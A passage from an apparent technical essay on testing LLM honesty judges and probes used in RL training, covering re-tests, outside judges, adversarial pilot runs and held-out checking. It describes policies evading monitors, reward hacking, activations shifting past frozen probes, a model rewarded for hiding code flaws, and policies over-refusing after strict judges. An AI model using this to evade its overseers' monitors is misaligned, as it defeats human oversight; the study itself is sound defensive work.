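| Missed lies among the 500 | 400 of 490 | 25 of 490 |
| Recall with the lower threshold | 86% | 27% |
| False-alarm rate with the lower threshold | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The AUC values assume that lies and honest transcripts are evenly mixed within each group of scores. Recall at the old threshold is 23% in both cases, so the difference is visible only in the scores. In the second case, the judge would have to flag about 8,000 more transcripts to reach 86% recall.

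The existing sample can usually distinguish these cases. About 20 of the 400 labelled transcripts should come from the 500 most suspicious, and around 16 of those would be lies in the first case, compared with one in the second. To calculate AUC, the developer again has to weight each labelled transcript by the number of transcripts it represents, which is 24.5 if it was unflagged and 1 if it was flagged.

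Cundy and Gleave's evasive policy resembled the first case. To check whether the coding agent does too, the developer needs to compare the scores of its lies with those of its own honest transcripts, because training may have shifted the honest scores too.

Twenty missed lies are too few to place a new threshold precisely, and the threshold will look better than it is on the labels the developer used to choose it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* used 540 labelled texts to improve its judge's instructions and held out another 108 to check the result. A developer who moves the threshold also needs a second labelled sample to check it.

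### Is the judge reading the same input?

A judge can fail a re-test, or appear to pass it, because its input differs from the input it received during validation. This happened with the probe that Zhou and Tao's software read at the wrong token. Before a re-test, the developer should run some of the old labelled transcripts through the software that will score the new ones and confirm that their scores haven't changed.

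For a text judge, the developer should check the instructions, the conversation format and the length at which the software cuts off transcripts. Wang's smallest judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that a 256-token limit had cut short. A judge of the coding agent could fail similarly if the software removed the end of a long log, where the failed tests appear.

For a probe, the developer also has to decide which model's activations it reads. Zhou and Tao scored the final transcripts of each run twice, once with activations from the model they had trained the probe on and once with activations from the newly trained policy. In one run, where 88% of solutions were cheating, the average score was 0.61 with the first model's activations and 0.25 with the policy's own. In another run, with 16% cheating, the scores were 0.25 and 0.54. The text was the same within each run, so changing the activations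 alone can make a probe look much better or worse. Neither version of the score tracked how much the policies cheated.

### Re-scoring by outside judges

Hand labels are expensive, so researchers often have a second language model score the trained policy's output. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, used gpt-oss-120b to give rewards and a Qwen model of similar size for the final evaluation. The two judges agreed closely, and the paper concludes that the improvement didn't come from exploiting the training judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) also used a separate judge, gpt-oss-120b, to evaluate the trained policies. One of its two training judges was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model from the same family, so the evaluation judge may make some of the same mistakes.

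An outside judge can reveal errors that only the training judge makes, but not errors that both share. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the invented refusals fooled both the gold judge and GPT-4.1. An outside judge also needs to be checked against human judgments. *From SFT to RL* checked 400 of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts by hand, found that it had wrongly accepted 59 answers, and chose a different judge.

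Outside judges can be useful even if their verdicts are unreliable, because they can help a developer decide which transcripts to label. Suppose an outside judge flags 600 of the coding agent's 9,800 unflagged transcripts. The developer labels 100 of these and finds 60 lies, then labels 300 of the other 9,200 and finds 4. The estimated number of missed lies is

600 × 60/100 + 9,200 × 4/300 ≈ 483

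This is close to the earlier estimate of 490 and uses the same 400 labels, but the margin of error is about a third smaller. The outside judge's mistakes do not bias the estimate, because the labels do not come from that judge. The developer must still sample the transcripts that both judges pass, since any dishonesty that both judges miss will be among them.

How2Everything is a good example of re-scoring, although it concerns quality and not honesty. Chang and colleagues trained three policies to write step-by-step instructions. Their judge, How2Judge, looked for failures that would prevent the reader from reaching the goal. In one example, instructions for selling a share of a jointly owned flat left out a compulsory 30-day wait. After training, the researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same outputs. The table gives the percentage of instructions in which each judge found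 no such failure:

| Policy | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 30.3 → 43.5 (+13.2) | 27.1 → 36.3 (+9.2) | 15.7 → 24.8 (+9.2) |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.5 → 48.6 (+10.1) | 32.6 → 41.4 (+8.8) | 20.1 → 28.1 (+8.0) |
| Olmo 3 7B | 27.3 → 37.9 (+10.6) | 20.6 → 31.7 (+11.1) | 13.5 → 20.3 (+6.8) |

Both outside judges gave every policy a higher score after training, so How2Judge's peculiarities can't easily explain the whole improvement. Five of the six gains are smaller than How2Judge's, which may mean that the policies partly learned to suit those peculiarities. But a stricter judge can also show a smaller gain in percentage points because it passes fewer outputs. Relative to their starting values, Gemini's scores rose more than How2Judge's for all three policies. The scores alone don't show how much of the improvement was real.

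GPT-5's independence is also questionable, because Chang and colleagues had trained How2Judge on about 73,000 of its verdicts. On the examples that people had labelled, How2Judge agreed with GPT-5 90.5% of the time and with the majority of the human labellers 80.5% of the time. Those human labels were collected to validate How2Judge, and the comparison after training used only model judges. A policy that had learned to exploit a weakness shared by all three judges would have produced similar gains.

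The experiment ran into one such weakness, a preference for longer text. In preliminary runs without a reward for keeping to the reference length, Qwen3 8B scored 67.0 with How2Judge, compared with 48.6 in the main run, and its instructions were 53% longer than the references. Chang and colleagues attribute the high scores to padding. They report outside scores only for the runs with length control, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 and Gemini would also have overrated the padded instructions. A word count exposed the problem. Developers of an honesty judge can similarly track the length of the agent's closing messages and the number of checkable claims in them, and label more transcripts if either changes sharply during training.

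## How is a judge tested against policies trained to evade it?

A developer trains a separate policy to get lies past the judge, labels that policy's transcripts independently, and counts the lies the judge misses. The developer uses this policy only for testing and never releases it to users. A re-test on one trained policy covers only the weaknesses found in that policy's training run. Another run might reveal others that the developer needs to know about before relying on the judge.

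Training a policy specifically to find a judge's errors can expose far more of them than ordinary training does. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked reward models that score general response quality. They trained a policy to write responses that the target model scored above average and a second reward model scored poorly. An attack succeeded if the target ranked the response above an ordinary one while a much larger "gold" model ranked it below. The adversarial policy succeeded on at least 99% of prompts. A policy trained on the target's score in the usual way succeeded on about 8%, even after three times as many steps as gave the best results.

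### Designing a pilot run

The simplest design is a small pilot run with the judge as the only reward. This works for maths, where the policy often can't find the correct answer and still gets full reward for a wrong one that the judge accepts. It works less well for honesty, because a policy can satisfy an honesty judge by admitting failure, so the pilot's reward has to favour lies. For example, the developer could give the coding agent tasks with planted test failures and reward only false reports that the judge doesn't flag. Because the failures are planted, the developer would also know which reports are false. The experiments in this section measured correctness, quality or willingness to answer, and none counted lies.

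If the pilot finds no evasion, the judge may be sound, or the run may have been too short or the measurements too coarse to reveal exploitation. The developer can check with a positive control, which repeats the run with a deliberately flawed judge, such as one that passes every report containing a certain phrase. If the policy doesn't exploit even that flaw, the pilot provides no evidence about the real judge.

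A policy may also fail to exploit a weakness in the judge because it never tells the kind of lie that the judge misses. To address this, the developer seeds the policy by first fine-tuning it on a few examples of lies that the judge is known to miss, so that it tells them occasionally. The pilot then shows whether training makes these lies more common.

Some weaknesses are easy to find without training a policy. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) covers programs that check maths, code and tool calls. It advises developers to look for wrong outputs that these programs accept, and to compare permissive versions with stricter ones.

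### Predicting which weakness a policy exploits first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) combined a judge-only reward, seeding and a positive control. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. The judges compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, but several also accepted non-answers, such as a single punctuation mark or a mere claim to be correct. The researchers studied 14 such patterns, all known from earlier work, and tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first.

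Their prediction uses a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N · p · m

N, the number of responses per training step, was 256. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and m is the judge's miss rate on that pattern. Exposure is therefore the number of responses following the pattern that the judge would reward in an average step at the start of training. The researchers estimated m by submitting an example of the pattern to the judge for each of 471 problems, and p by sampling the starting policy 4,000 times.

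Suppose the coding agent's judge misses 90% of lies about skipped tests and 60% of lies about failed tests. In every 1,000 transcripts, the agent tells one lie about skipped tests and 20 about failed tests. With 256 transcripts per step, the exposures are 0.23 and 3.1 expected missed lies per step. We should expect the agent to exploit lies about failed tests first, even though the judge catches a larger share of them.

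The maths policy produced the patterns unprompted in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that every pattern had each share once across three seeds. The policy's tendency to produce a pattern therefore didn't depend on how readily a judge accepted it. They counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

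The positive control was a judge built to accept every answer that lacked the required box. The policy exploited this judge from step 150, after about 300 accepted responses, so the set-up could detect exploitation within its 300 steps. An unseeded policy trained against a real judge with known weaknesses did not exploit them, and produced only five responses of the 14 kinds in 76,800 samples. Seeded policies exploited the same judge in all three runs on hard problems, so the judge was not robust. The unseeded policy did not exploit it because it rarely wrote those kinds of response.

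Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 33 main runs with seeded policies, which covered seven judges. The researchers also repeated four runs with one pattern blocked by a rule, and ran six with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure pointed to one pattern, while either the miss rate or the propensity pointed to the other. The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern to be exploited:

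| Runs | Exposure | Miss rate alone | Propensity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs with exploitation | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| One pattern blocked | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Two seeded patterns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The miss rate did better at predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the runs with the four main judges, its AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The judges' accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, worse than chance. One fine-tuned judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

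Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. Policies had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before its exploitation became visible, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. In the runs with two seeded patterns, exploitation always began within the predicted window, but the windows were wide, typically running from about step 44 to step 153.

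The forecast covers only the first weakness. In three of the six runs with two seeded patterns, the other pattern took over by step 300, although its initial exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. The judge accepted it more often than the first pattern, which gave it an advantage once the first made up most of each group. A developer who stops the pilot at the first sign of exploitation would miss the later change.

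All the exploitation occurred on problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on problems it had solved five to seven times. GRPO's scaling of rewards offers an explanation. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, the advantage of an accepted answer is

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives an advantage of 1.9, and about 64% of answers to easy problems, which gives an advantage of 0.7. A judge could therefore pass a pilot that uses only tasks the coding agent usually completes, yet fail on harder ones.

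The evidence comes from one small policy on one type of problem, and the seeded runs of the main experiment share three starting policies. The researchers could detect only the 14 patterns on their list. Seeding can therefore test whether training amplifies known weaknesses, but finding new ones still requires a separate search.

### Which of a judge's errors spread to new prompts?

A policy may learn to exploit a judge's error only on the prompts where it encountered that error, or on all prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, distinguished these cases in 814 training runs. Their policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know".

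In some runs, the researchers made a more exact version of the deliberately flawed judge by choosing its errors themselves. One such judge accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a fixed but arbitrary rule. After the policy was trained against it, the judge accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, which is what chance would give. The policy had memorised individual answers that the judge accepted and had learned nothing that helped it on new questions.

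Errors that follow a visible pattern spread much further. The table gives the effect of each kind of error on new questions as a share of its effect on the training questions:

| Judge's error | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers that every judge accepts | 26% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
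| Rejects right answers to certain kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

In an extreme case, a policy trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence because its judge accepted it. This happened in one of three runs.

A judge that wrongly rejects a few correct answers can teach a policy to refuse many similar questions. Among 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia, and the 8-billion-parameter policy answered 12 of them correctly before training. When a fairly lenient judge accepted all 12 correct answers, the trained policy refused 5% of new former-state questions whose answers it had known. When the researchers changed only those 12 verdicts to rejections, the trained policy refused 90%. Policies trained with strict judges had not forgotten the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't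 know", these policies correctly answered at least 90% of the questions they had refused.

A pilot for an honesty judge should therefore measure both false alarms and misses, separately for each kind of task. If the judge wrongly flags honest reports about database errors, the coding agent may stop reporting those errors. Overall figures can hide this. Compared with equally strict random rejections, strict judges in the experiment changed which questions the policies refused but hardly changed how many. Yue and Vance did not establish whether such effects also occur in long, open-ended answers.

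As in a re-test, the developer needs fresh prompts, or a memorised error could look like a general weakness.

### Can a cheap judge or a small policy stand in?

A pilot with a cheaper judge informs the planned run only if the two judges share weaknesses, and judges often share some. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that the same short, empty answers frequently earned positive verdicts from specialised and general-purpose judges. Judges can also share false alarms. When one of Yue and Vance's strict judges rejected a correct answer to a question from the dataset with the capitals, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges also led the policies to refuse questions about the capitals of former states.

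Zhou found that training against several judges at once can lead judges outside the training to accept more wrong answers. When an answer earned reward only if judges from three model families all accepted it, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that had no influence on training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Other weaknesses are specific to one judge. Among the judges that Lyu and colleagues examined, a specialised 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted almost no non-answers. A general 35-billion-parameter model accepted one pattern on 85% of problems and hardly any other patterns, while a related 27-billion-parameter model never accepted that pattern. *RLSR* (2025) reports that policies quickly exploited small judges, while GPT-4o resisted. In Wang's offline comparison, answers learned against the weakest judge hardly fooled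 a judge from another family, which also suggests that a very cheap judge is a poor substitute.

A weakness in the cheap judge is therefore a reason to check the planned one. Without further training, the developer can run the planned judge over the pilot's transcripts to measure how often it misses each kind of lie, then sample the planned policy to measure how often that policy tells them. Together, these rates show how often lies would get past the planned judge. But a pilot against the cheap judge can't be relied on to expose weaknesses that only the planned judge has, so using the planned judge in the pilot is safer if the developer can afford it.

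The policy's size also matters, but not in a consistent direction, so a developer can't apply a simple correction to the results of a small policy. In Wang's experiments, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy took about 26 steps to push the Qwen 3B judge's miss rate halfway to its maximum, while the 1.5-billion-parameter policy took about 37. Against Qwen 7B, the smaller policy was slower, taking an estimated 192 steps compared with 90, though that difference largely disappeared at a lower threshold.

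### What does a pass mean?

A pass means that this policy found no evasion with this training budget and this much exploration. The same judge might fail if the policy were trained with another seed. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma policy, using five seeds, and three of the five policies learned to exploit the judge. If each run had a 60% chance of exploiting the judge, a single pilot run would find no exploit 40% of the time, and three pilot runs would all find none about 6% of the time. Even five runs without an exploit would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a chance above 45% per run.

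The length of the training run matters as much. In three of Wang's four runs with the larger policy against the Qwen 7B judge, the miss rate got halfway to its maximum, at steps 51, 88 and 90. In the fourth, it had not done so by step 150. If reaching that halfway point counted as failure, a 50-step pilot would have passed the judge in all four runs.

A pass also depends on the method of attack. After Bukharin and colleagues twice retrained a reward model on the weaknesses they found, their attack no longer succeeded, but a different one might still work. A report of a pass should therefore include the starting policy, the number of runs and samples, the difficulty of the tasks, and whether the positive control detected exploitation.

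### Does deliberate evasion overstate the risk?

One objection is that training a policy to evade a judge exposes weaknesses that ordinary training would never find. The gap between 99% and 8% in the reward-model experiment supports this, as does the unseeded maths policy, which did not exploit a weak judge.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most careful evidence for the objection, with its main predictions and analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained small models on 250 programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. The programs looked like honest attempts, and the reward came from the tests, not a judge. Over 400 steps, the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow in two model families and fell in the third. Doubling the training length made no difference. In the main family, policies trained on a much larger set of tests ended only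 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks. A quick check before training predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs, but those rewards did not add up to a measurable loss of ability.

Zhang limits this result to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short training. A larger run may explore more outputs than that experiment or a pilot did. The unseeded maths policy wrote five of the known non-answers in 76,800 samples. At the same rate, a run with 100 times as many samples would contain about 500. Lyu and colleagues' policies needed between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation became visible, but the comparison is rough because the judge would not accept every such answer, and rewards spread over a much longer run might have less effect. A larger policy may also produce kinds of lies that the pilot policy never did.

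A judge that fails a deliberate test therefore has a weakness, but the planned run may not exploit it. The developer can estimate that risk by checking how often the planned policy already tells the lies found in the pilot. If none appear in 4,000 transcripts, the policy probably tells them less than once in 1,300 transcripts. A training run of ten million transcripts could still contain 7,500 such lies.

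## What should a developer do when the re-test fails?

A re-test can fail because the policy has become worse, the judge has become unreliable, or both. If independent labels show that the trained policy rarely lies, the developer can still use the policy but can no longer rely on the judge to monitor it. The coding agent in the worked re-test is a harder case because it lied less overall but got more lies past the judge.

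### Repairs that don't retrain the judge

Discarding the run wastes its computation and leaves the developer with the original agent, which lies in 20% of its transcripts. A run with another seed may turn out much better, as some of Zhou and Tao's did, but the new policy needs its own labelled sample.

If the judge's ranking is mostly intact, the developer can lower the threshold instead, which takes less work. This is safest when the judge only monitors a finished policy, because the policy no longer adapts. If the developer trains the policy again with the new threshold, it can adapt to that too.

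A stronger KL penalty, off-policy training or a shorter run limits how much the policy can learn to evade the judge, but also how much it can improve. In the earlier worked example, raising β from 1 to 2 would cut undetected lies from 6.2% to 3.7% of outputs. But total lies would rise from 9.0% to 11.0%, because the policy would stay closer to a starting policy that often lies.

The developer could also use a stronger judge, give the existing judge more computation, or pair it with a critic that argues against the policy. The extra computation adds up quickly, since each of Wong and colleagues' longer runs produced about 100,000 responses to judge. The new judge also needs its own re-test.

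Sometimes it is better to fix the task, for example by having the task grader rerun the tests. Easier tasks can also help, because honest work earns reward more often on them. Without a judge, all of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard coding problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easy ones.

Finally, the developer can respond to flags without penalising the policy. When Wong and colleagues dropped the responses a probe flagged, the policy's activations did not shift to evade the probe, though policies still cheated in ways it had missed from the start. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turning the description into principles, and training the policy to follow them. The essay predicts that this would teach less evasion than a penalty, but does not test this.

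### Retraining the judge on the lies it missed

After a failed re-test, the developer can train the judge on the lies it missed and then train the policy again, but the new judge will miss other lies, and the next policy can move towards those. The old failures are now training data, so catching them is weak evidence that the judge will catch new ones. To re-test the new judge, the developer has to label fresh transcripts from a policy trained against it.

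Each round also requires more labels if the judge improves. If 5% of unflagged transcripts contain lies, a developer has to label about 400 of them to find 20 that do, and about 4,000 if the rate falls to 0.5%.

A probe may need a different repair, because training can change the policy's activations so that the probe fails even on old kinds of lies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the scores that probes gave their activations. In the experiments on harmful requests, the penalty from a frozen probe fell to zero while the models kept complying. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary, although the two groups remained easy to separate. Refitting the probe after every training step substantially reduced harmful compliance.

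The researchers then used refitted probes to train Qwen3 14B for honesty. Its honesty score on 100 MASK prompts rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. A separate language model scored the answers, so the measured gain doesn't depend on the probes' own scores. However, the researchers used the same MASK score to choose the best checkpoints, which probably inflated the result, and training lasted only 30 steps.

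The refits reused the original labelled texts, so they adapted the probes to changed activations but not to new kinds of lies. A developer whose probe reads the trained policy's own activations should run the old labelled transcripts through that policy. If the probe now misclassifies them, the developer can refit it without new labels. If it still classifies them correctly, the policy has probably started producing lies that the old set doesn't cover.

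Wong and colleagues trained a probe on responses from three earlier runs in which policies had cheated, then used it as a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the same seeds, no policy took up cheating, and the activations did not shift to lower the probe's scores. With seven new seeds, the probe still largely suppressed cheating, but the policies started learning to evade it again. Their activations shifted enough to lower its scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as with a probe that had not been trained on this kind of cheating.

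### Do repeated rounds converge?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) provide the most systematic evidence in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, though they measured general response quality, not honesty. In each of four rounds, they collected new preference labels on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and optimised a policy against it. The labels came from a much larger reward model instead of humans. The gap between the two reward models' scores shrank over the rounds, but improvement slowed after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every variant.

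Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than training it on only the latest data. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable than continuing from the previous round's policy, because policies that had exploited a reward model often failed to recover even when the next reward model was better. For the coding agent, this suggests training the judge on data that includes every lie found so far and discarding the policy that told them.

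The variety of the failures matters as well. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) trained detectors of organised manipulation campaigns alongside agents that tried to evade them. The researchers then froze each detector and trained fresh agents against it from three different starting points. In the worst case, a detector that had never adapted missed 81% of the activity it should have caught, one that had adapted to agents from a single starting point missed 64%, and the full method's detector missed 23%. Even that detector's miss rate rose by 6 to 8 percentage points during the new attack.

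Repeated rounds can therefore make a judge much harder to evade, but these experiments give no reason to expect its miss rate to reach zero. None of them tested an honesty judge over several rounds of newly found lies.

### Checking without training

The developer could instead remove the judge from training and use it only to decide which policies to accept. Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) that this is fundamentally different from training against the judge.

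In his example, 90% of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, one that doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended. 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test, but a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. If training penalises failing the test, a model that passes is probably still aligned only about 10% of the time, because training makes the misalignment undetectable instead of removing it. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another idea at random, half of the models that pass are aligned. Getting a model that passes this way takes five or six training runs on average.

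The same calculation applies to an honesty judge. Suppose that 30% of runs with a certain recipe yield a deceptive policy, and that a held-out judge misses 20% of those and passes every honest one. The probability that an accepted policy is deceptive is then

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) = 0.06 / 0.76 ≈ 8%

Repeating training until a run passes doesn't change this figure, because every run uses the same recipe and the judge doesn't influence that recipe. The developer needs 1.3 runs on average. If the judge had been part of the reward, and training had turned every deceptive policy the judge would have caught into one it missed, every run would pass and 30% of the accepted policies would be deceptive.

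The 8% is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. The 20% is the share of deceptive policies that the judge misses, not the share of lies, so measuring it precisely takes many deceptive policies. If the judge missed two out of ten, the 95% interval for its miss rate would be 6% to 51%, and between 2% and 18% of accepted policies could be deceptive.

The developer may not know how often the recipe fails either. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that each failure is evidence that the recipe is poor. Suppose the recipe is equally likely to be a good one, with 10% of runs deceptive, or a bad one, with 50%. If the first run passes, the probability that it is deceptive is 8%, as before. If the first run fails and the second passes, the probability is 13%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is 16%. The probability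 rises because the failures show that the recipe is probably the bad one.

MacDermott also accepts that checking achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### How a held-out judge gets used up

After a failed run, most developers would adjust the data, the reward or the length of training before trying again, and keep the changes that made more runs pass. But some of those changes may help policies evade the judge instead of making them honest.

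Suppose that each change to the recipe halves the share of runs the judge catches. Half of the runs affected become honest, and the other half become deceptive in ways the judge misses:

| Changes made | Honest | Deceptive, caught | Deceptive, missed | Deceptive among accepted runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 24% | 6% | 8% |
| 1 | 76% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| 2 | 79% | 6% | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 80.5% | 3% | 16.5% | 17% |

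After three changes to the recipe, 19.5% of runs are deceptive, down from 30%. But the judge now misses 85% of the deceptive policies, and an accepted run is about twice as likely to be deceptive as before. The developer has been training against the judge by hand. This is slower than training with a penalty, because each run yields only one verdict, while a penalty uses a verdict on every transcript. MacDermott makes a similar point about ordinary machine learning, where developers use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next. This can overfit to the validation data, but in practice it does so much less than training on that data.

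If a developer uses a held-out judge to choose the best-scoring checkpoint, that judge also stops being an independent test. The developer should therefore record every decision that the judge's verdicts have influenced, and reserve another judge or a fresh labelled sample for the final test.

If the judge is a probe, the developer may be able to train a replacement. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind expects a new probe will usually work after a policy has been trained against a frozen one. He worries more about regularly refitting the probe during training, which might leave the policy with activations that no probe can read easily. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. After Qwen3 14B was trained against refitted probes, new linear probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on instructed lies, compared with 0.99 before. On MASK, the AUC was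 0.69 to 0.72, but it had been only 0.73 before training.

A new probe may share weaknesses with the old one. The judges that Wong and colleagues held out of training lost almost as much accuracy as the judge used in training, so the developer also has to measure the new probe's miss rate on the trained policies.

### When is it worth training against the judge?

Keeping a good judge out of training can mean giving up a gain in honesty. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policy, trained with a high-recall probe, lied much less often than the original model.

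The reply to MacDermott expresses the trade-off in odds:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds of honesty before the check × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | deceptive)

In the example with 30% deceptive runs, the odds that a policy is honest are 70 to 30, or 2.33, before the check. An honest policy is five times as likely to pass as a deceptive one, so a pass raises the odds to 11.7, which is equivalent to the 8% chance of deception given above. Training against the judge may improve the odds before the check, but it tends to reduce the ratio of pass rates. If the judge becomes useless, training has to reduce the share of deceptive runs from 30% to below 8% to do better than checking. If training has no effect on the deceptive policies that the judge would have missed, it must make at least 92% of those that the judge would have caught honest.

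The developer can also train against one judge and hold out another for checking. Suppose training against the first reduces the share of deceptive runs to 12%. If the second judge still misses 20% of deceptive policies, only 3% of accepted runs are deceptive, and training was clearly worthwhile. If the second judge's miss rate has risen to 70% because the two judges share weaknesses, 9% of accepted runs are deceptive, slightly more than with checking alone.

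To choose between the two approaches, the developer therefore needs to use independent labels to measure, for each recipe, the share of runs that yield a deceptive policy and the held-out judge's miss rate on those policies. As long as honest policies nearly always pass, the developer can multiply the odds of deception by the miss rate and prefer the recipe with the lower product.

Earlier results suggest that training against a judge is more likely to work when the judge has high recall, the KL penalty towards an honest reference is strong, and training is off-policy. Using several different judges may also help. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for hiding flaws in code from monitors. Reasoning helped the model evade either a monitor that saw only the code or one that also saw the reasoning, but not both monitors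 at once. Penalising what a judge finds in the chain of thought is unlikely to work when the task reward still favours lying, which fits OpenAI's advice to hide reasoning from graders.

Whether to train against the judge or hold it out also depends on how many runs the developer can afford. A developer who can afford only one run, and must use the result, gains nothing from a check and should choose the recipe that most often produces an honest policy. A developer who can afford several runs, but has no good measurements yet, is safer holding the judge out at first. The developer can still train against the judge in a later run, but it can't independently check a policy that was trained against it.
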